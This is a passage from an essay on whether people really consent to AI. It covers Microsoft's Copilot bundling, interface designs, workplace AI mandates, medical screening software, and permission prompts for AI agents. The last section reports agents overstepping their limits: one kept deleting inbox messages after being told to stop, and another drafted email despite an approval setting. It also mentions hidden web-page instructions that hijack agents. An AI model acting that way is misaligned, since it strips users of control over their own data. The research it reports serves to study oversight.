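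The ACCC alleges that Microsoft did this deliberately. It told the court that hiding the plan "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, called the Office apps "essential in many people's lives" and said they had few substitutes. Whether subscribers paid voluntarily depends partly on whether she is right. On Colburn's account, a subscriber who thought she would lose Word unless she accepted Copilot did not accept it voluntarily if losing Word was more than she could reasonably bear. Someone who writes an occasional letter could have moved to a free program such as LibreOffice, but a family with years of shared files would have found that much harder.

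Microsoft (2025) apologised that November, conceding that it "could have been clearer". It emailed subscribers offering to refund the difference in price, back to their first renewal after 30 November 2024, if they switched to Classic by the end of the year. Classic might not receive new features. Subscribers who wanted to keep Copilot did not have to do anything. Some people received a faulty refund link at first, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*, and the ACCC said it would continue to seek penalties and compensation.

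Under the refund offer, a typical subscriber to the Personal plan could get A$50 back by giving up Copilot. The number who switched would be hard to interpret as a measure of how much people valued it, because people who liked Copilot and people who never opened the email both stayed on the more expensive plan.

In its defence, Microsoft admits that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plan, according to the law firm Maddocks. Microsoft also says that, apart from currency adjustments, these were its first price increases since the products came to Australia more than ten years earlier. No judgment has been reported. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained from it, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, it can use a share of turnover instead. If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for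 a year on the more expensive plans, they would have paid at least A$108 million extra, so the penalty could be well above A$50 million.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation in July 2026. British subscribers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic. Microsoft moved them to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out, and it no longer offers Classic to new customers, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026). New subscribers therefore cannot choose the cheaper plan that existing customers had trouble finding. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA promises an update by the end of the year and cautions that nobody should assume the company broke the law.

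### How interfaces wear down refusal

A company can discourage users from refusing AI features even if it hides nothing. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) spent four months, starting in September 2024, collecting 90 examples of AI features added to 53 existing apps and programs.

Many of the designs put AI where people were likely to press it. In the note-taking program Notion, AI features took up almost a third of a toolbar, and pressing the space bar could open the AI assistant, while other commands required a slash. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in a pop-up tip and whenever someone selected text. WhatsApp added Meta's AI to the search bar that people used to find contacts and old conversations. Such designs also make usage figures less reliable if a company counts everyone who opens the assistant, because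 the count will include people who opened it by accident when typing a space.

Other designs made AI harder to remove than ordinary features. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of each user's list of conversations, even if the user never wrote to it, while friends the user didn't message moved down. Notion let people delete any field in a database except the AI summary, which they could only "ignore". Strava, an app for recording exercise, introduced AI comments on workouts without a way to turn them off. YouTube users could turn off automatic dubbing, but only one video at a time.

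When the programs did let people refuse, they seldom offered a firm "no". The button was more likely to read "maybe later", which let the company ask again. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of giving in or pressing the wrong button each time the question appears. If it appears once, 95 percent of users will refuse. If it appears every week for a year, only 0.95⁵², or about 7 percent, will refuse every time. Real users may get quicker at dismissing the question, or angrier, but a company that keeps asking will still get more acceptances without improving its product. Turning a feature back on with each update has a similar effect, since users have to refuse it again each time.

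Companies have an innocent reason for some of this. People rarely look for new features, so designers have always advertised them. Beignon and colleagues don't claim that the designers meant harm, and they acknowledge that "deceptive" is not quite the right word when users know they are using AI. But the same companies drew much less attention to other settings. On X, for instance, users had to go through five steps to stop the company from using their data to train AI. If companies only wanted to tell people about their options, that setting should have been prominent too.

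The collection does not show how common these methods are, because the researchers gathered examples from apps they and their acquaintances used and through appeals on social media. They also did not measure whether the designs changed people's behavior. Their main concern is the environmental impact of AI, so they had reason to notice its promotion more than that of other features.

### Why so few Firefox users turned AI off

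Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let its users refuse AI entirely, an option other companies had avoided offering. When Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive in December 2025, he talked about bringing AI into Firefox, and many users were furious. Mozilla responded quickly, releasing AI Controls in February 2026 that let people turn off particular AI features or all of them at once, including any added later.

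In August 2026, Enzor-DeMeo reported in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that about 1 percent of users had turned AI off completely and 3 percent had turned off particular features. At least 96 percent had left everything as it was.

He thought it would be a mistake to conclude that people loved AI, and cited a survey in which 59 percent of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. His figures fit several explanations. Some users were satisfied, and he says that most found value in features like translation. Others were probably indifferent, because they could ignore a feature such as Firefox's chatbot panel without turning it off. Some had never heard of the controls. Others disliked AI and knew about the switch but never got round to using it, so the default left the features on for them.

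Most Firefox users chose a browser other than the one that came with their computer, so they are probably more willing than most people to change a setting. A similar switch on an ordinary phone might therefore get even less use. But Firefox also lets people stop sending usage data to Mozilla, and those who do are probably more likely to turn off AI as well. If the 1 percent figure comes from usage data, it excludes these people.

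An experiment on search engines shows how researchers could tell these explanations apart. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied why so many people use Google, the default in most browsers. They required some desktop users of Google to choose between search engines. Microsoft's Bing gained just 1.1 percentage points of market share, which suggests that few people had stayed with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance.

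Preference alone doesn't explain why people use Google. Hardly anyone picked Bing when asked to choose, but when the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing for another group, many never changed it back. The researchers attribute this to inattention. They also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. Many had thought Bing was worse than it was, so their earlier preference for Google rested partly on a mistaken belief. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would be 15 percentage points higher if people had accurate beliefs, paid attention and could switch without effort.

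People who accept money to try Bing may be more open to it than those who refuse. Google and Bing are also so alike that users may not care which they have, but they may feel more strongly about whether to have AI at all. Mozilla could still run the same kind of experiment by showing some new users a screen that makes them choose between AI on and AI off, with neither selected in advance. If 20 percent chose "off", the 1 percent figure would have missed most of them. If only 2 percent did, ignorance of the switch would explain very little of why so few people turn AI off.

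Mozilla could give another group a browser with AI turned off at the start. Suppose 10 percent turned it on. Since only 1 percent turn it off when it starts on, about 89 percent of users would keep whichever setting Mozilla picked for them. That would be evidence that they paid little attention to the setting or cared little about it, but almost no evidence that they approved of AI.

Enzor-DeMeo concludes that being able to turn AI off matters most, even if few people do it. He has a point, because someone who knows about the switch and leaves AI on has made a choice, and can change it later. Mac users have no single setting that lets them do this. But the switch does not make AI any more of a choice for people who have never heard of it, and Mozilla has not said how many people that is.

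### Agents that work for the user

Some people are happy to have an AI agent but don't want Apple, Microsoft or Google to control it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that control will matter more as agents take over more of what people do online. They distinguish *platform agents*, which serve the interests of a company that stands between users and sellers or publishers and that owns the agent, from *agent advocates*, which the user controls and which act only for her. If she asks for printer ink, a platform agent might favour the platform's own brand or a seller that pays for advertising, whereas an agent advocate should buy whatever suits her best.

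They expect platform agents to win by default because the big platforms already have the users, the data and the money to buy competitors. They also predict a new kind of lock-in. An agent that has handled someone's affairs for years will have a record of her habits and preferences, and if she moves to a rival, she will have to start again without it. Typists stayed with QWERTY because they had already learned it, whereas she would stay because of the information her agent had built up about her. A right to take those records elsewhere would make switching easier, if another company's agent could use them.

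To avoid this outcome, Kapoor and colleagues propose that people run agents on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. That would require capable AI models that the platforms do not own and public access to the computing power to run them. It would also require common technical standards and regulators who prevent platforms from shutting out competitors. This is a large programme, and even if it succeeds, most people will not run their own software if a free agent comes with their phone.

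If a Microsoft 365 subscriber had told an agent advocate to keep her costs down, it could have started the cancellation, found the Classic plan and switched her to it. But an agent can do this only if the company gives it access. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an authenticated agent in her place, because the agent is only exercising a right she already has. In return, the agent would have to disclose its purpose and whom it is acting for. Companies would have to be open about how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available.

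American law currently gives companies much more freedom than that. Many websites forbid automated access in their terms of service, and some block agents without telling anyone. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, a court issued a preliminary injunction, and Pattison and colleagues see an emerging rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from the user. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) gives the example of Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack and changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using Slack data. Boulos works for Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from a right of access. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because it has its own shopping assistant to protect.

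### Security, and the choice of no agent

Companies also have security reasons for keeping other people's agents out. A shop that receives a correct password cannot easily tell whether it came from a customer's agent or a thief, particularly when agents imitate ordinary browsers to avoid being blocked. A malicious web page might hijack a customer's agent and place an order in her name, leaving the shop to deal with the refund. Automated visitors can also strain a website. In 2000 a court stopped Bidder's Edge, which gathered listings from several auction sites, from searching eBay after its software had come to account for about 1.5 percent of eBay's daily traffic. Most of the bots that evaded blocks in the past were copying prices or sending spam, so companies had good reason to treat them all as hostile.

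These dangers justify precautions, such as limiting how many requests an agent can make or asking the customer to confirm a new delivery address. They are a weaker reason for banning every outside agent, especially if the shop lets its own agent do the same things. But a shop can't test thousands of outside agents as thoroughly as its own. A bank could reasonably require an unfamiliar agent to be certified before letting it move money. The principle of least restriction doesn't settle how strict the bank may be, because the bank will argue that nothing milder would work. A court or regulator would have to decide.

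A different objection is that being able to choose among agents is not the same as being able to refuse them all. Bushell wanted Apple Intelligence off, and replacing it with a competitor's assistant would not have satisfied him. Similarly, competition between car makers does nothing to end what Illich called the radical monopoly of cars. A right to delegate might even make agents harder to refuse, if companies neglected their ordinary websites and phone lines as more customers sent agents.

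Pattison and colleagues' proposal starts from the customer's right to use a service herself, but it does not require the company to let her keep doing so. A legislature could add that requirement. A disabled customer who finds the website unusable could then have her agent book a ticket, and her neighbour could still book his without an agent.

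## When an employer or a service provider makes the choice

Even if the law gave customers a right to book flights without an AI agent, an airline might still require its clerks to use one and use a chatbot to answer passengers' complaints. Neither the clerks nor the passengers chose the product, and they can avoid it only by giving up the job or the service.

### What employers have required

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo he had sent to his staff. He had earlier invited them to experiment with AI, but had decided that this was "too much of a suggestion". He now required teams to use AI when building prototypes, and to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more people. Performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Lütke told employees they were "welcome to try" to opt out of learning to use AI,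 but that he did not think this was feasible. He set no minimum amount of use and named no penalty, so employees who considered refusing had to guess the consequences.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bought licences for two AI coding assistants and heard that it might take several quarters to get all the engineers started. He gave them until the end of the week to sign up, though they did not yet have to use the tools every day. That Saturday, he held a meeting for those who had not signed up. In his account, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*, some had just come back from a trip, while others had no good reason, "and they got fired". Signing up did not guarantee anyone's job either, since Coinbase laid off 14 percent of its employees in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

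By 2026 some of the largest employers had made AI use count towards promotion. In February the consulting firm Accenture began tracking some senior staff's weekly logins to its AI tools, and told them that only people with "regular adoption" would be considered for leadership posts. The rule exempted staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts (Burleigh, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, 2026), so Accenture could evidently choose leaders without this requirement. KPMG began rating employees on whether they had met the firm's AI goals. At Meta, a worker's "AI-driven impact" now affects promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

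These penalties differ in severity. By Colburn's standard, an Accenture manager who learns the tools to win a promotion does so voluntarily, even if she resents it, because she could reasonably be expected to bear staying in her present job. The same is not true of an engineer who would lose his salary, at least if he has no savings and no other offers. A dispute at Meta shows how the milder penalty might become the harsher one. The company laid off nearly 8,000 people in May 2026, and 26 employees have sued, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. They allege that Meta considered AI activity when it decided whom to dismiss, and kept counting it while they were on medical or maternity leave. If they are right, people lost their jobs partly because of a measure they could not improve while on leave.

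### What a quota produces

Many employers measure AI use in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. At Meta, one employee ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by token use. The leader used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 108,000 a second, and no one could have read more than a tiny fraction of that text. Using more tokens to look productive is now called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed its own ranking because of this practice, but Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company still measures AI use.

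Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, could see what employees typed to meet such a target. A Chinese medical-device company had given about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that searched its internal documents. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to make 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, if they kept falling short.

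Use rose quickly, but much of it was for show. Among employees who used the assistant, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Activity surged at the end of each month, and 31 percent of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work. Other employees didn't comply. Two months after the order, only about 55 percent of all employees had ever tried the assistant, based on the sum of first-time users in each month. Either managers were slow to enforce the rule, or many employees would rather risk a small fine than take part.

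After three months, headquarters halved the target to 100. Some branches passed this on immediately, others took months, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year. Gong and colleagues compared employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not. The lower target cut use by 29 queries a month per person, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed. Among about 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

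The sales figure is harder to explain than the rest. If each abandoned query took a minute, employees saved half an hour a month, which is far too little time to sell 7 percent more. Perhaps they used the assistant better once they stopped thinking about the quota. Or perhaps the branches that acted promptly on a memo from headquarters were better run in other ways, though their sales had not been growing faster beforehand. The evidence about the queries is stronger, and it matters more for consent, because an employer that requires AI use can't cite the amount of use as a sign that its staff want the product.

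### The employers' case

Employers have long chosen the tools their staff use. An accountant doesn't choose the firm's spreadsheet program, and most people would think it odd if she demanded a say. She agreed to work under the firm's direction, and the firm pays for the software and answers to clients for the results. Some of the staff at the medical-device company were also passing up useful help. A salesperson took 40 to 60 minutes to prepare for a hospital visit by hand and about 10 with the assistant.

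Requiring people to use a tool can also give them the experience they need to decide whether they want it. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes a trial at an online education company, where sales staff rarely used an AI tool that matched prospective students with teachers. The company made them use it for a limited time, and they kept using it afterwards. Cao, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the team had not expected this and had wanted the compulsory period only to test the tool fairly. The staff's use of the tool after the requirement ended is far better evidence of what they wanted than their use during it, provided they believed their managers no longer cared whether they used it.

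The comparison with a spreadsheet is weaker in two respects. Few firms ever paid bonuses for using spreadsheets more often, whereas several now reward AI use regardless of what it achieves. A worker who relies on AI may also lose a skill she would have taken to her next job, as the endoscopists seem to have done, so the employer is making a decision about a skill that is partly hers.

Some employers have accepted the first point. The language-learning company Duolingo made AI use a separate performance measure in 2025 and dropped it after employees complained that it encouraged using AI for its own sake. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said that if AI can't help with the job, "we're not going to force you," in remarks quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources managers. SHRM mentions that Accenture changed course too. Cost has been another reason. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking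 approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that companies were changing their incentives as they received the bills for AI. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, still grades employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*.

### How many workers have to use AI

These companies are unusual. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and only 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use reached 44 percent in technology but no more than 17 percent in most other industries. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. That share is lower than the 53 percent of employees partly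 because it counts every business equally, whatever its size, and partly because employees use AI on their own initiative.

Formal requirements are even rarer. In a third-quarter survey for the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6 percent of workers had an employer that required AI use, 34 percent had one that left it optional, 5 percent had one that banned it, and 55 percent had one with no official policy. Since 63 percent of workers in the survey used AI at least occasionally, fewer than one in ten users were required to. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), based on 2,078 American workers, also found that 6 percent were required to use AI.

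Managers report far more compulsory AI use than workers do. CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports a poll of 1,295 business leaders, 58 percent of whom said their company required AI. That figure includes companies that require it only for certain jobs, but 24 percent of the leaders said the rule covered every role. If those companies were of average size, about a quarter of workers would have to use AI, four times as many as workers report. A firm that sells AI tools for writing CVs ran the poll and may have reached unusually enthusiastic companies. Staff may also take as advice what their leaders call a requirement.

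Employers often pressure workers to use AI without ordering them to. In a survey of 1,047 full-time professionals by the hiring platform Howdy, 51 percent said their employers officially expected them to use AI, and another 24 percent said there was an unofficial expectation, Macao News reports. Some workers can still refuse as long as nobody checks. In a survey of 918 employed adults by Omni Calculator (2026), 26 percent admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, most often out of pride in their own work.

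### How colleagues can compel without an order

Suppose ten people process insurance claims. Each closes 20 files a day without AI and 26 with it, and their manager expects everyone to keep up with the team's average. When one of them starts using AI, the average rises to 20.6, and the others barely notice. When eight of them use it, the average is 24.8. The two who still work without AI close 20 files a day, as they always have, but that is now 19 percent below the average they are expected to meet. Nobody told them to use AI, and a survey would record it as optional.

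*Labor market traps* (Posner, 2024) describes a family of such problems. Workers are in a labor market trap when they stay in a job even though they would be better off if it disappeared or if they all left together. In one example, lawyers put up with an overbearing managing partner because each earns more by working with the others than by leaving alone. Posner distinguishes these traps from ordinary obstacles to changing jobs, such as the time it takes to find a new one. Workers could escape a trap by coordinating, but they can't remove ordinary obstacles that way.

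Posner's closest parallel to the claims office is holiday leave. Nearly half of Americans with paid time off take less than their employer offers, and 49 percent of that group worry about falling behind. Each person who skips a holiday makes it riskier for the next person to take one. Posner does not discuss AI, but the claims handlers have the same problem if they dislike working with it. A handler who gave it up alone would drop below the average, but if all ten gave it up, the average would return to 20 and nobody would be behind.

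With AI, the claims office closes 60 more files a day, and people with burst pipes get their money sooner. This is an important difference from a pure contest for status, in which everyone spends more and ends up where they started, as in the parents' experiment, where many wanted AI for their own child but not for schoolchildren in general. The handlers may be trapped while everybody else gains, so the trap alone doesn't justify stopping them from using AI, but it is a reason to ask whether they share in the gain through pay or shorter hours.

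Lütke has described this kind of pressure openly, calling Shopify a "red queen race" after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. If the company grows by 20 to 40 percent a year, he wrote, employees must improve by at least as much "just to re-qualify". After three years, an employee would have to be between 1.7 and 2.7 times as good as when she started. Few people could improve that much without AI, so they would be under pressure to use it whether or not performance reviews covered AI use.

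Help from colleagues may also become harder to get. In the CNBC survey, 23 percent of workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, and 44 percent of those wanted to save time and avoid interruptions. A new employee who would rather learn from a colleague may have to consult a chatbot first.

The number of workers in a trap is unknown because these surveys did not ask whether people would prefer a workplace where nobody used AI. The closest figure comes from the CNBC survey, in which 35 percent of workers thought junior staff should not be allowed to use AI at all, though for most respondents that ban would apply only to other people. Posner suggests that unions could coordinate workers inside a firm but doubts they can do much about a trap that extends across a whole profession. A claims handler who quits over AI gains little if the next insurer judges her by the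 same average. Her manager could relieve some of the pressure more simply by setting a fixed target in advance.

### Klarna's customers

Customers have even less say than employees over how a company answers them. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, customers were as satisfied as before, and a typical enquiry took under two minutes instead of 11.

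The comparison of times makes the assistant look better than it is if it mostly handled easy questions, such as when a refund would arrive. The satisfaction scores may also have hidden a problem, because the average can stay the same when many people with simple questions are a little happier and a few with a disputed debt are much less happy.

In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the results had been of "lower quality" and that the company would start hiring people again, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). But Klarna still used the assistant for most chats, and began with a small pilot of human agents so that customers who wanted a person could reach one.

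Klarna could reverse its decision within months because customer service agents are much easier to replace than the experts who left Stack Overflow. It also had a reason to reverse it, since a shopper who dislikes its service can usually pay by card instead. A tenant with a question for the only housing office in town can't go elsewhere, and the office loses no income by leaving her with a chatbot. Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence of how soon a public body or a monopoly would correct the same mistake.

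### Fewer agents, and what that means for callers

Klarna's figure of 700 agents measures how much work the assistant took over, not how hard it became to reach a person. A company that cuts its customer service staff may take longer to answer callers, or it may answer them sooner.

An invented call centre shows why. Each day it receives 600 easy calls that take six minutes each and 300 hard ones that take 20. That makes 9,600 minutes of work, and the staff have 10,000 minutes available. A chatbot then takes over all the easy calls, leaving 6,000 minutes of work. If the company cuts its staff by a third, those who remain have about 6,700 minutes. They are busy 90 percent of the time instead of 96, so a caller with a hard problem will probably get through faster. If the company cuts its staff by two thirds, those who remain have about 3,300 minutes, and almost half of the hard calls will go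 unanswered.

Employment falls in both cases, but reaching a human becomes easier in one and much harder in the other. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how long people wait, how many give up, and how many steps it takes to get past the chatbot to a person. Companies have these figures but seldom publish them.

### Patients who are not told

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, AI is taking over work for which there was never enough staff. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe CAD4TB, software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Health programmes in Tanzania and elsewhere have used it for screening. It can run in remote places without an internet connection or anyone trained to read an X-ray. Brown and Yamoah call such systems autonomous agents because a clinic can act on a result without a human reviewing it first, although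 the software only classifies patients.

According to Brown and Yamoah, patients are not told that software has read their X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. Brown and Yamoah describe a similar gap in Zambia, where clinics use AI to screen for diabetic eye disease, and in Ghana, where mobile phone companies offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to see a doctor. Some users get their first medical advice from these chatbots.

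Brown and Yamoah reviewed published documents and did not interview patients or observe clinics. For Zambia especially, the evidence is that studies of the software's accuracy do not cover what patients knew. Some nurses may well have explained the software to patients, but Brown and Yamoah found no rule requiring them to, and as of 2024 no African country had formal AI regulation.

A villager in Tanzania is legally free to decline the X-ray. If she does, she may have to travel to a city hospital and wait for a radiologist, or go without a diagnosis, and untreated tuberculosis can kill her and spread to her family. She is like Olsaretti's rich patient, who will die without an unpleasant drug. The villager has no decent alternative, but the clinic did not take one away, so the lack of one does not invalidate her consent. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists to save money and then offered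 patients the software would have a weaker defence.

The health programmes' argument also depends on the software being good enough. In an early study in Tanzania, the software had an 84 percent chance of rating a tuberculosis patient's X-ray as more suspicious than one from a person without the disease. In a later study at three sites in Zambia, a different system did as well as radiologists. Either system is probably a large improvement for someone whose X-ray nobody would otherwise have read.

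Brown and Yamoah want every system to let a patient or clinician obtain human review. How much that would help depends on who requests it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis, and the software flags 18 of them along with 200 healthy people. Those 218 go on to a laboratory test, which will catch most of the false alarms. The other 782 go home, including two who are ill. Those two most need a human review, but they have just received a negative result and have no reason to request one.

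At two minutes per X-ray, a radiologist would need 26 hours to check everyone the software had cleared, and a clinic with that much radiologist time would have little need for the software. Checking only the 80 cleared X-rays with the most suspicious scores would take less than three hours and might well find one of the two.

A shortage of radiologists is a good reason for not offering one to every patient, but it does not explain why nobody tells patients that software is reading their X-rays. Brown and Yamoah suggest that a health worker could tell them aloud, in their own language. Some patients might then refuse screening out of distrust, come to harm, and infect people around them. A clinic could reduce that danger by also explaining that it uses the software because no doctor is available, and that a laboratory test will follow if the software finds anything.

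## Permission prompts: does clicking approve amount to oversight?

Unlike a patient who doesn't know that software is reading her X-ray, someone who uses an AI agent on her own computer usually has a chance to object, because most agents show a permission prompt before certain actions. Even after the traveller has connected her email and bank card, her agent may ask again before it sends a message, buys a ticket or deletes a file.

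*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, lists what effective oversight requires: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for when something goes wrong. A prompt gives the traveller power and authority over the next action. Whether she has the relevant facts depends on what the screen shows and whether she reads it.

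### How agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The systems differ in how users state their wishes and in what makes the agent comply. The main types are:

| Type of permission | What the user decides | What can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | Each action, as it comes up | The program waits for her answer |
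| By category | A standing rule, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending" | Ordinary code, or an AI model that interprets the rule |
| "Always allow" | Whether the agent may use a certain tool from now on | Nothing, once she has agreed |
| Automated check | Whether to use the check, if the product lets her choose | A second AI model that looks for dangerous actions |

A user can also tell the agent what not to do, but then she depends on the agent to obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Ordinary code is more dependable because it applies a rule the same way every time, whereas an AI model may not, and planted text can mislead the model.

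Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most gave users either frequent prompts or an automated check that they could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users for every action that needed permission and did not let them approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. In Claude, they chose "Needs approval" for email, but Claude created a draft without a prompt. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. An unsent draft is harmless, but a user who expects to see every action has less control than she thinks.

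"Always allow" can also cover more than the user has in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to search some files for prices while answering a customer's question. The user is tired of prompts and chooses "Always Allow", thinking of her sales folder. But the permission applies to the whole search tool, so the agent can later search everything in her home directory. If she has approved the email tool in the same way, the agent can send what it finds to a stranger. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions and identified 291 actions that went beyond what the user had first approved, all of which "Always Allow" would have let through. These included deleting a folder that belonged to a different project.

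### The risks, and what providers say about them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about its programming agent, describes four ways an approved action can go wrong. The agent may understand the goal but go further than the user would want. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating something shared as the user's own. It may follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, file or message. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not see in practice at the time. Private data can leak in any of these ways, since an agent that can read a mailbox and send messages has the access needed to leak it.

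Providers warn users about these risks mostly in general terms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that companies tell users their AI can make mistakes and encourage them to "double-check" its work, but give them hardly any way to do so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that approves or blocks the agent's actions, and warns that it "does not eliminate risk". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

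A user could not estimate her risk from such warnings. She would need to know something like this:

Expected loss = number of actions × share that are harmful × share of those that get through × average cost

Anthropic has reported that in March its check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. To estimate her losses, a user also needs to know how often her agent attempts something harmful. Suppose it takes 20,000 actions a year and each harmful one that gets through costs her $500. At that miss rate, she should expect to lose $170 a year if one action in 10,000 is harmful, and $1,700 if one in 1,000 is. She can't learn from the warnings which rate is closer to her agent's, although under most providers' terms she would bear most of the loss.

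### What people do when an agent asks

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers, and 62 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

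People may overstate how careful they are, and those who volunteer for a study of permissions may be unusually interested in the subject. In a May 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, though, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. When the researchers then offered narrower standing permissions, such as permission to search a single folder, participants chose these in 46 percent of their decisions, compared with 13 percent for "Always Allow" in ordinary prompts. The sample was tiny and the researchers were testing their own system, but the result suggests that some people will grant a permanent permission if its scope is narrow enough.

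Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A programmer may recognise "python3 setup.py" as a routine command, but approving it runs whatever code is in the file.

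People clicked through consent screens long before AI agents existed. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to accept. The researchers suggested that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click without thinking.

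Cookie banners gave Europeans more practice at clicking approve. According to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study on a German shopping site, more than 60 percent of popular European websites displayed these banners after a new privacy law took effect in 2018, and users soon grew tired of them. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested banners on 150 students. Those who saw a highlighted "select all" button accepted cookies for more purposes than the others, remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often.

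People might take more care with an agent that could delete their work than with a cookie banner, where a careless click seldom does much harm. Anthropic reported in March that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless.

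To find out how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

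The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing prompts with its automated check. But the test measured what people did rather than what they said they did, and even if the testers had caught two or three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

### What an approval rate can hide

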